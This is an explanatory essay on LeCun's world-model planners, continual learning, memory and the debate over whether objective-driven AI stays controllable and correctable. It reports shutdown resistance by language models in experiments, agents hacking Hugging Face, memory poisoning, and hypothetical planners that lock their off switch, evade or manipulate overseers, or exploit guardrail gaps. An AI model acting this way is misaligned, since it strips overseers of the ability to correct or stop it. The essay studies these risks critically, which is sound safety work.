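Finding an old record is easier than noticing that it no longer applies. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest a bike route. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases and tested each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request such as planning the week's commute. The best model tested got 55.2% right. Systems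 often retrieved the newer information but did not act on it.

Chao and colleagues treat this as the same problem as the hidden trolley. The assistant cannot see the state of the user's life, so it has to maintain a belief about that state from messages that each reveal only part of it. On this view, persistent memory needs a model of how things change, even if the memory is text. For example, if the user breaks a leg, a record of what they said in March is not enough to work out which of those facts are affected.

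### Writing new knowledge into the weights

An external store suits facts and events, but is less suited to skills or a better sense of how wet floors affect the wheels. To learn those, the system would have to change its weights. Because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights, learning one thing can erase others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small language model twenty invented facts, one after another, including that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it questions that required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. The model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when it had trained on one repeated sentence per fact, and 46% when it had trained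 on 24 varied examples per fact.

Retention of an old fact depended on how the team taught the later ones. After the team taught ten more facts by repetition, accuracy on the original fact was 8% to 9%, regardless of how they had taught it, compared with 44% to 48% when they taught the ten later facts with varied examples. A system that learns on the job would therefore have to learn every new fact from varied examples to protect the old ones.

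Changing fewer weights can reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a layer with a million memory slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. This is close to the associative memory LeCun describes, although it sits inside the network. To teach a new fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text. After 1,000 new facts, the model's score on a test of older knowledge had dropped by 11%. On the same facts, the score dropped by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

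Models also forget less when they learn from a large, varied body of text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on text dated after their original cutoffs, and five of them also improved on questions about earlier events. This works well for updating a model once a year, but a cart has to learn from single events.

No method does everything well. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts best but is sensitive to unreliable rewards. Methods that only change the prompt adapt quickly but do worse on later tasks.

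### A world model that learns while planning

LeCun and three colleagues at New York University have built a JEPA world model that keeps adjusting its weights during use (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system plans as usual, carries out the first few actions and compares the resulting latent state with its prediction. It then changes a small part of its weights to reduce its prediction error on the five most recent observations, and plans again. The adjustment requires no labelled data and adds at most 0.03 seconds to each plan.

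The gains are large when the original training used little data. A model trained on only 1,000 recorded attempts at pushing one shape of block succeeded in 28.1% of trials with that shape. Adaptation raised its success rate to 60.8%, higher than the 43.5% achieved by an unadapted model trained on sixteen times as many attempts. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, adaptation raised success from 53% to between 66% and 79%, depending on which layers the team updated.

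AdaJEPA does not keep what it learns from one episode to the next. Each episode starts from the same pretrained model with an empty list of observations, and no episode in the experiments lasts longer than 30 rounds of planning. The predictor also has little access to the past, because its input is only three frames, five time steps apart. AdaJEPA is therefore direct evidence that a system can have a world model, and even improve it while acting, without persistent memory.

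Saving the adjusted weights would preserve what the model learned, but it could also bring back catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute their largest gains to the model specialising in the current shape, which may make it worse with the next one. They suggest combining their method with continual learning as the next step.

A system may also fail to act on what its model has learned in its weights. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), which reuses three of the AdaJEPA models, points out that in some tasks the planner scores only the end of a plan. The planner can then put off correcting for a slippery floor until later moves, which replanning replaces before the system carries them out. The paper's method instead plans with the original model and uses the adapted one to translate each action into the command that should produce the intended effect.

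### Safety with a memory

Persistent memory makes some safe behaviour possible. If a nurse tells the cart on Monday to stay out of a room, the instruction is of little use unless the cart remembers it on Tuesday. Memory also helps investigators find out why a system hit someone, because they can check records of what it observed, predicted and did. Latent states are of limited use for this because people cannot read them directly, so the system should also keep the camera images and commands.

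Persistence also preserves errors. A stale entry can make the planner start from a situation that no longer exists, and every prediction and safety check then builds on that error. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from an event. If the cart fails to open a door because someone is leaning on it, and records that the door is locked, it will avoid the door from then on and never discover the mistake. Wu and colleagues found that such lessons are hard for a system to learn even from the right material. A coding agent given exactly the records it needed answered 90% of questions correctly overall but only 52% of those about recurring problems. An attacker who plants false or harmful content in a memory can likewise influence a system long after the first contact.

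How well people can correct a memory depends on where it is stored. They can read an external store, find the false entry about the door and delete it. But other entries may depend on it, such as a longer route the cart worked out to avoid that door. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories each entry came from, so that changing a memory triggers a review of the entries derived from it. The paper also recommends keeping outdated entries as history, because entries that no longer guide decisions may still explain past ones.

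In LeCun's 2022 design, deleting the record of an episode would not remove its influence on the critic or on any policy trained on past plans. To remove that influence, engineers would have to retrain the critic and the policy without the episode or restore copies saved before it.

Information is hardest to delete from a model's weights, because a wrong answer does not prove that the information is gone. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which their model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. Training had made the sentence stating the fact more probable, and in the typical case 69% of that increase remained. A hospital that had to erase a patient's data could not rely on questioning the model to confirm that the data was gone.

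Changing the weights also undermines earlier safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification", because a model's test reports, safety reviews and official approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, though the model's behaviour could still change. External stores raise a similar problem, because a test of an agent with an empty memory is weak evidence of how it will behave after a year of taking notes.

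A reset returns the system to a state that people have tested. AdaJEPA does this automatically after every episode, so a bad lesson can do harm only until the episode ends. For a system with persistent memory, engineers could regularly save copies of the weights and the memory store, and go back to the last good copy. Going back would also erase any valid instructions and corrections since then, including the nurse's, so someone would have to restore them. The audit log should be separate from the memory the planner uses, so that a reset doesn't destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

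## Why is controllability said to hold by construction?

LeCun's case for the fourth requirement, controllability, rests on how a system chooses its actions. Developers of language models train them to behave well, whereas LeCun wants a system whose decision procedure allows it only to pursue its assigned goal within fixed limits. He has claimed since at least 2023 that such a system would be controllable, usually adding the words "by construction". The meaning of this claim depends on the sense of "controllable", a word people use in at least four ways.

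### Four senses of controllability

Control engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Suppose the hospital cart runs on a straight track, with position *p* and velocity *v*, and its motor changes the velocity by *u* each second:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₁ = *v*ₜ + *u*ₜ.

If the cart starts at rest at 0, the inputs 10 and −10 leave it at rest at 10 metres after two seconds. More generally, a linear system *x*ₜ₊₁ = A*x*ₜ + B*u*ₜ with *n* state variables and no limit on the inputs is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank *n*. For the cart, the columns are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If the state also includes the position of a parked trolley that the cart cannot move, *n* rises to 3 but the rank stays at 2, so the system is not controllable.

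Controllability in this sense concerns what the inputs can achieve, whoever chooses them, so a stolen car is as controllable as any other. The reachable states also include harmful ones, such as the cart jammed against a patient's bed. An AI system could therefore gain more control over its surroundings while people lost control over the system.

The other three senses concern the relation between a system and the people responsible for it.

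| Sense | What it requires of the cart | Does LeCun claim it holds by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | Motor commands can bring it to any position and speed | No |
| Goal-following | When sent to the pharmacy, it works towards that and nothing else | Yes |
| Staying within constraints | It keeps a set distance from people on the way | Yes |
| Corrigibility | It lets a nurse stop it halfway or change its objective | No |

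A cart that drives through a crowd to reach the pharmacy is following its goal but breaking its constraints. If it never moved, it might satisfy every constraint but would achieve nothing. A cart could also reach its goal within its constraints and still dodge a nurse who reaches for the off switch, if stopping would keep it from the pharmacy and no constraint forbids dodging.

LeCun told Manyika that people will remain the bosses of AI systems and decide what they work on. But a system could accept a task its users chose in advance and still resist when they later change their minds, so this doesn't establish corrigibility.

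### What LeCun has promised

LeCun made his strongest claim about constraints in TIME's *Yann LeCun* in 2023, where he proposed hard-wiring objectives so that a system "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails".

LeCun's best-known statement about goals comes from Newsweek, where he said that people could give the new systems goals and "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The blog post *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025) reproduces the passage and attributes it to Newsweek's AI Impact interview series with Marcus Weldon. LeCun made the statement in April 2025 or earlier, while he was still at Meta. VentureBeat repeated it after AMI's funding round in 2026.

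In the Newsweek passage, the controllable thing is a whole system that includes a representation of the world, while VentureBeat applies the description to "world models based on JEPA". But a world model has no goals to accomplish until engineers add an objective and a search.

LeCun told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic in July 2025 that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). Taken literally, this is too strong, because a planner can fail at its task, as the robot arms often did. The design could at most ensure that the system attempts nothing else.

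By April 2026, LeCun was putting this more carefully. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he said that systems with guardrail objectives "will not knowingly produce actions that will produce dangerous results". The word "knowingly" excludes harm that the system fails to predict. If the cart hits a patient because its world model predicted an empty room, that contradicts his 2023 promise but not his 2026 one.

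LeCun often compares AI safety to jetliner safety. He told TIME that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers died in the process. He told Thompson that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance must also pass tests and get official approval.

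The comparison with jetliners doesn't support the claim that controllability holds by construction, because people trust jetliners for their test results, millions of flights and crash investigations as well as their sound design. Objective-driven systems don't have such a record yet.

### The claimed benefits

The first advantage LeCun claims for planners over language models is an explicit goal. He told Thompson that a prompt is "a very weak specification" because its effect depends entirely on the model's training. A planner has a task objective that engineers can write down. But the robot planners minimise the distance between two latent states, and training determines which differences between scenes count as large. An engineer can therefore read the objective without knowing whether a spilled cup of water would change that distance.

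Changing the objective also gives the planner a new task without retraining. The robot planners do this on a small scale, with the same network taking on a new task for each new goal image. This is a clear advantage over a policy trained for a single task, but a smaller one over a language model, which can also switch tasks without retraining when given a new prompt. On this point, LeCun's case for planners over language models depends on an objective being a more reliable instruction than a prompt.

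People or a supervising program can also examine a plan before the system carries it out, because the planner has already computed the actions, the predicted states and the cost of each state. A hospital could require the cart to get approval whenever its predicted guardrail cost exceeds a set level, and investigators could later compare the predictions with what happened.

Inspection is harder in practice than this suggests. People cannot read latent states without a decoder that turns them into images or words, and the decoder can make mistakes. If the cart replans often, it may carry out only the first action of a plan that someone approved. V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one short movement at a time, which gives a reviewer little idea of where the arm will end up. A hierarchical planner would help if its upper level produced steps such as "fetch the medicine, then take the lift", but each macro-action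 in HWM is four numbers, which a reviewer couldn't read either.

The most important safety benefit is that the system applies its limits each time it acts. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview at Davos, describes guardrails that constrain the system at inference time (while it is in use). A system that has only learned from examples of good behaviour may act differently in an unfamiliar situation. A planner would still compute the guardrail cost in that situation and reject any plan that exceeded the limit.

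### The contrast with fine-tuning

LeCun has given two main arguments that training cannot make language models controllable. The one in his Harvard slides concerns accumulating errors. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

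The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Language models can now check their work, notice errors and try again. Without this ability, Claude's part in a proof with 17 million lines would have been practically impossible. Errors also accumulate when a world model builds each prediction on the last, so the formula gives little reason to prefer a planner.

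His other argument is that training can't cover every possible prompt. He told Manyika that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but there is "always a long tail" of prompts outside the training set. According to Stellar Moments, he argued at Davos that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour because its training covers only a tiny subset of possible prompts.

Arithmetic supports his claim. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A billion different training examples would cover about one in 10⁸⁵ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but developers could not train a model on every sensible one either, so they have to rely on the model to generalise from its training examples.

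A planner also has to generalise. V-JEPA 2-AC learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, which covers a tiny fraction of what could happen in front of a robot. It may predict the wrong outcome in the long tail of situations the video didn't cover. If engineers also train the guardrail objective on examples, which LeCun allowed for in his answer to Thompson, it may likewise be wrong in situations those examples didn't cover.

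LeCun's approach still has an advantage. The cart can compare each prediction with what its camera records next, so it can correct its predictions without anyone labelling the data. A language model gets no comparable signal about whether its answer was appropriate. It is also easier to set a fixed speed limit near people than to collect examples of every situation in which the cart should slow down. But the cart can't safely learn by making mistakes that could injure someone.

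The incidents of 2026 give this dispute a practical test. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed poorly designed sandboxes, the isolated computing environments that should have contained them. In Seoul that autumn, he said the incidents had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, which better architecture and safety engineering could fix, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

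If LeCun is right about the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed their goal and lacked effective constraints. This supports his demand for limits that apply when a system acts. It fits less well with his complaint that a prompt specifies a goal only weakly, because these agents apparently pursued theirs effectively.

A secure sandbox would have blocked the connection whatever the agents predicted, so it would also have worked without a world model. A guardrail objective would have worked only if the latent state represented which computers the agents were allowed to use and the world model predicted that their commands would reach other computers.

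### The argument in five premises

LeCun has not set out his safety argument as a proof, but it can take the form of one. Let *s*ₜ be the real state at step *t*, *ŝ*ₜ the predicted state, G the guardrail objective and *g* the highest guardrail cost a plan may have. The argument then needs five premises:

1. All actions come from the optimiser.
2. The optimiser finds plans that satisfy the limit, so G(*ŝ*ₜ) ≤ *g* at every step.
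3. The world model is accurate wherever the search goes. It may underestimate the guardrail cost by at most ε, so G(*s*ₜ) ≤ G(*ŝ*ₜ) + ε.
4. The guardrail objective captures the harm, so every harmful state has a cost above *g* + ε.
5. Nothing alters the objectives.

The limit and the accuracy of the model together imply that no real state during a plan costs more than *g* + ε. Every harmful state costs more than that, so none occurs. For example, if *g* is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, every harmful state must cost more than 0.7. The first and last premises extend the result to all of the system's actions for as long as it operates.

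The logic is sound, so any weakness must lie in the premises.

The architecture ensures that all actions come from the optimiser only if the system plans every action, but LeCun also allows for policies that act without planning. Engineers could fix this by first running each action the policy proposes through the world model and the guardrail objective, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a policy useful.

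Controllability could also fail when the system produces text, because LeCun would still use a language model to put its answers into words. A system that writes medical notes acts through its text, and the language model could add the wrong dose, so the system would have to check the finished text too.

The architecture can partly ensure that the optimiser's plans satisfy the limit. If the limit is hard, a program can block any plan that exceeds it, even if the search was poor. But it cannot guarantee that an acceptable plan exists.

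Replanning makes this harder. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 metres per second in a narrow corridor, needs 4 metres to stop and plans only one second ahead. When a bed is 5 metres ahead, the cart can still stop. But a plan to keep going passes the check, because after one second the cart will be 3 metres from the bed and will not have hit anything. By then it is too late to brake. Engineers who use model predictive control avoid this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which a known safe manoeuvre is possible. The cart would have to end each plan with enough room to stop. LeCun's design could include such a rule, but a world model and a guardrail don't guarantee one.

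For each system and each place where it will work, engineers have to show separately that the world model is accurate wherever the search goes. Average accuracy on recorded data is not enough, because the search favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, a problem called model exploitation. In the corridor example, the model predicted a guardrail cost of 0.1 for a plan whose true cost was 5, so ε would have to be at least 4.9.

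LeCun wants future systems to know how reliable their predictions are, which would help them avoid risky plans, and to use this knowledge for learning. When a prediction is uncertain, he told Manyika, "you should take the action, observe the result" and correct the model if necessary. His example is an infant in a highchair who throws toys on the floor to see whether they fall. But for a cart near a patient, uncertainty should be a reason to hold back. A system that is both curious and safe would need a rule for when it may experiment, and that rule would depend on predicting which experiments are harmless.

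The architecture has a place for a guardrail objective but does not supply its content, so it does not ensure that the objective captures the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2023, LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails was less difficult than people made it out to be, because it was similar to designing laws for people. But two years later, he told Thompson that designing or training the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though he thought it was feasible.

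The comparison with laws is less reassuring than he suggests. Legislators leave gaps in laws, which judges fill by considering what the law was for. Taxpayers with good advisers look for gaps to exploit. An optimiser searches for gaps in its guardrails in much the same way, but no judge interprets the guardrails before the optimiser acts.

A guardrail also covers only the period that the planner predicts. If the cart parks in front of a fire exit, nothing bad happens in the next ten seconds, which is about as far ahead as the longest plans in the robot simulations went. The critic is supposed to estimate how bad later outcomes will be, but it has to be trained on experience, and most hospitals have too few fires for that. Designers could forbid parking near exits, but only if they thought of the problem beforehand.

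**Does anything alter the objectives?** LeCun's architecture is meant to prevent this by making the guardrails immutable. His Harvard slides also recommend adjusting only the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't lead to the predicted outcome. But the configurator can change how much a drive counts, and anyone with access to the software can change the objective function itself. A planner that can write files on its own computer might also be able to change it.

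Learning can change what a guardrail measures even if nobody edits the guardrail. Suppose it limits the cart's speed whenever a particular number in the latent state exceeds 0.8, and that number is high when a person is nearby. If later training changes the encoder, a nearby person may produce a value of only 0.6, and the guardrail would not limit the cart's speed. In any system that is supposed to keep learning while it works, engineers would have to freeze the part of the encoder that the guardrail uses or test the guardrail again after every update.

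LeCun's claim about goals is easier to defend than his claim about guardrails, because following a goal requires less than safety does. For the system to attempt only its assigned task, all its actions must come from the optimiser, nothing may alter the task objective, and that objective must express what the user wants. The system does not need an accurate world model to do this, though with an inaccurate one it will pursue the right goal badly.

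### Keeping the modules separate

A planner made of separate modules should be easier to understand than a single network that turns images into actions. If the planner steers a cart left, an investigator can check which outcome it predicted for each direction and how it scored those outcomes. But this explanation is correct only if each module does the job its name describes, and training can produce modules that don't.

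If engineers trained all the modules together to lower the predicted cost, the world model could lower it by predicting empty corridors and open doors, whatever the camera showed. Dangerous plans would then satisfy the guardrail objective, which is evaluated on those predictions. LeCun's 2022 design avoids this particular problem by giving each module its own training target, which for the world model is accurate prediction.

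Separate targets may not be enough to ensure controllability. DRC, the Sokoban player, learned to plan although its designers gave it no planning module, so a policy trained on many finished plans might also learn to plan. It would then choose actions by its own internal criteria, which might not match the written objectives. In LeWAM, the policy and world model are also less separate, because they share an encoder and train together.

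Researchers could test for both problems. They could give the system different objectives and check whether the world model still predicts the same result for the same action in the same situation. LeCun's configurator could bias these predictions because it prepares the other modules for each task. To find out whether a policy has learned to plan, researchers could use probes to look for plans inside it and alter any they found, as Bush and colleagues did with DRC.

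## Can the objectives be written so that the system stays correctable?

LeCun's architecture has a place for objectives that limit what a system may do, but someone still has to write them. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that nobody knows how to do this for a highly capable planner. He took the drives that LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of the agent's score, and worked out how a planner might satisfy them. He concluded that some would give the planner reasons to escape human control, and that the ones meant to make it kind would probably fail.

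### Drives that favour escaping control

LeCun's 2022 paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. For a robot, hunger means a low battery. If the world model predicts that people may decide not to recharge the robot, plans that guard against this will have a lower expected cost. The robot might talk people into recharging it, or find a way to recharge itself without asking. People could also cause the robot pain or fail to give it anything new to explore, so the other two drives favour the same kind of plan.

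Byrnes doubts that removing these three drives would help. A system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal that people want it to have, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it reasons to avoid interference. He also does not expect good treatment to make the system kind. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and they may cooperate only as long as it benefits them. Most people also have motives such as friendship and compassion, which engineers would have to build into a machine separately.

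### A learned score for joy and praise

LeCun suggests social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings, with a negative weight for pain, and train a network to predict the result. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

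A robot could get the highest score by strapping people to beds and giving them morphine and heroin until they thanked it for continuing. Byrnes sees nothing in the proposal that would prevent outcomes of this kind, though he does not claim that this one would follow.

The design relies on two networks being accurate in unfamiliar situations. The score has to generalise from the labelled frames to everything the robot will later see, and the critic has to generalise from past costs to the costs of untried plans. The planner searches for low costs, so it tends to find the cases that these networks wrongly rate as good. In one of Byrnes's examples, films of happy people happen to trigger the score. The robot starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score far above anything a real person could. The critic's errors become more dangerous in a system that can invent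 new technology, because many of its possible plans have no precedent.

Unlike model exploitation, this problem would remain even with a better world model. The robot may predict exactly what its film will look like, but the intrinsic cost still scores the film wrongly.

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the score generalise, but it would also make labelling harder. If someone is physically comfortable but emotionally distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the latent state represents, and people cannot read latent states. Another commenter suggested training networks to translate latent states into text, and keeping the upper levels of the world model almost unchanged for about five years at a time so that people could keep up. Updating those levels so rarely would conflict with the aim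 of a system that keeps learning.

Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, since human brains also plan and humans are sometimes kind. He also sees an advantage in LeCun's design, because engineers know which part of the system is the world model and which is the critic. His main complaint is that the 2022 paper gives the problem a few sentences, when he thinks researchers should solve it before they make such planners more powerful. By 2025 LeCun himself was calling the design of objectives and guardrails unsolved.

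### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Byrnes's argument about drives applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro described several such means in 2008, including self-protection and acquiring resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

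Suppose the hospital cart gets a reward of 1 for delivering medicine and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that a nurse will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it can lock the cover over the switch without losing any reward, doing so raises its expected reward to 1, so it locks the cover, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive.

A guardrail can change the result. If it subtracts 0.1 for locking the cover, that plan is worth only 0.9 and the cart leaves the switch alone. But the cart might also be able to go through the basement, where the chance of meeting a nurse who would stop it is 1%. The guardrail has no penalty for that route, so that plan is worth 0.99.

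The example shows an incentive but not how common or strong such incentives are. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying switched on can serve one of them while harming another, such as respect for people's wishes. He also argues that an emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to comply. These arguments are reassuring only if the agent has such goals, and LeCun's planner would take human wishes into account only if engineers had put them into its cost function.

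Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a goal of protecting people may not keep a system correctable. Killing them would defeat the goal, but influencing the few who can override the system might not. If a hospital system adds up the welfare of 10,000 people and five of them can switch it off, manipulating those five lowers the total by at most 0.05%, provided the harm stays with them and welfare cannot fall below zero. The system would gain by doing so if avoiding an override raised everyone's expected welfare by 0.1%. Clark assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and places no value on being corrected.

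Clark also discusses an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards particular choices. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open, but thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. Clark replies that his own argument doesn't assume random desires, because stopping an agent early would hinder any goal that takes time to achieve. But he concedes that this only shows the agent has an incentive to avoid being stopped, and that it doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

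Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but clear instructions mostly prevented it. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models in the middle of a series of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing them to allow it reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In follow-up tests of three leading models, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply. The models may therefore have been trying to finish the task they had been given, which is consistent with Russell's argument.

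### LeCun's replies

LeCun has argued for years that machines will not want to survive or dominate unless people build those desires into them. In 2015 he told Business Insider, in *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, that there was no reason for AI to have self-preservation instincts and that engineers could give it altruism instead. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument at length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and, in some species, a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argued that AI need not have either drive because it did not evolve this way.

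LeCun used the orangutan example again in a TIME interview, saying that a drive to dominate would be useless to orangutans. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species.

The evolutionary argument is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a desire for power. But it does not apply to the cart, which locks its switch without any such desire. The forum post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* adds that even animals often seek dominance to get other things, such as mates or food.

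LeCun answered the coffee argument directly when Russell raised it on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion, in which LeCun gave five replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself.
- Only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
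- People could add new terms to the objective when they discovered bad behaviour.
- Even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

He compared building an AI without safeguards to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they had given a powerful system the wrong objective when, for a time, they had it select posts to maximise clicks. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

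LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". That may be true of animals, but not of the planner he proposed three years later, which compares plans by their total predicted cost. If avoiding an off switch lowers that total, the reduction counts as much as an equal reduction from any other source.

LeCun's own research has weakened another of his points. In 2019 he reassured Russell that almost no AI system was autonomous. He said engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then ran without referring to the objective, so they had no way to find new strategies for achieving it. The objective-driven architecture does refer to its objective every time it acts. LeCun bases his claim that it will respect guardrails on this, but it also makes Russell's argument apply.

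### Where the two sides talk past each other

In much of the debate, the two sides were answering different questions. LeCun and Zador denied that machines would have a built-in urge to dominate, which Russell had never claimed. Russell showed that, in one simple model, the best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling a person who might switch the agent off, whereas LeCun was asking whether competent engineers would build such a system. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner criticised both sides for not asking how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy. Turner and colleagues later proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. But engineers don't choose reward functions at random, so we can't infer from this result what a carefully written objective would favour.

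By the end, LeCun agreed with Russell that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought the remaining disagreement was partly about acceptable risk. He said LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned objectives, but Russell would not be when the stakes were existential.

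LeCun compared AI to machines that engineers made safer over time, reminding Russell that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. That process works because an aeroplane does nothing to prevent an investigation or a redesign. Byrnes and Russell fear that a planner could predict that people will correct it and choose actions that prevent them. LeCun's case for gradual improvement is strong if the system stays correctable, but otherwise engineers may not get the chance to learn from its mistakes.

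### A fixed objective protects its own mistakes

In the 2019 debate, LeCun said AI would be easier to control than humans because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a system's handlers could teach it to behave. Three years later he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable and subject neither to learning "nor to external modifications".

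A fixed objective prevents a system from gradually learning bad goals and stops an attacker from changing its goals, but it also preserves any mistake that engineers made when they wrote it. The critic cannot correct the mistake, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost and so reproduces any error in it. The configurator cannot add a missing drive either.

The remaining way to correct such a system is to switch it off and install a new version, so it matters a great deal whether the system has a reason to let people do this.

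### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple model of a robot and a person. It cites LeCun's 2015 interview as an example of the view that an AI would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. In the model, the robot can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise U, but only the person knows U.

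Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +1 and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, an informed person will allow the good action and prevent the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot gains 0.4 by deferring. In general, when the person always chooses correctly, the gain over the robot's next best option is

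Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about U without any loss. A lightning strike that switched the robot off half the time would give it no information about U, and waiting for the strike would reduce the value of acting from 0.2 to 0.1.

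The result changes when people make mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the action is good, where *p* is at least one half, and let *q* be the probability that the person chooses correctly, whether the action is good or bad. With the same stakes of +1 and −1, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* + *q* − 1. The robot should therefore defer only if *q* is greater than *p*, that is, if the person is more reliable than the robot's judgement.

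| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, and it loses by deferring to anyone who might be wrong. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is certain and mistaken would not let its engineers switch it off either.

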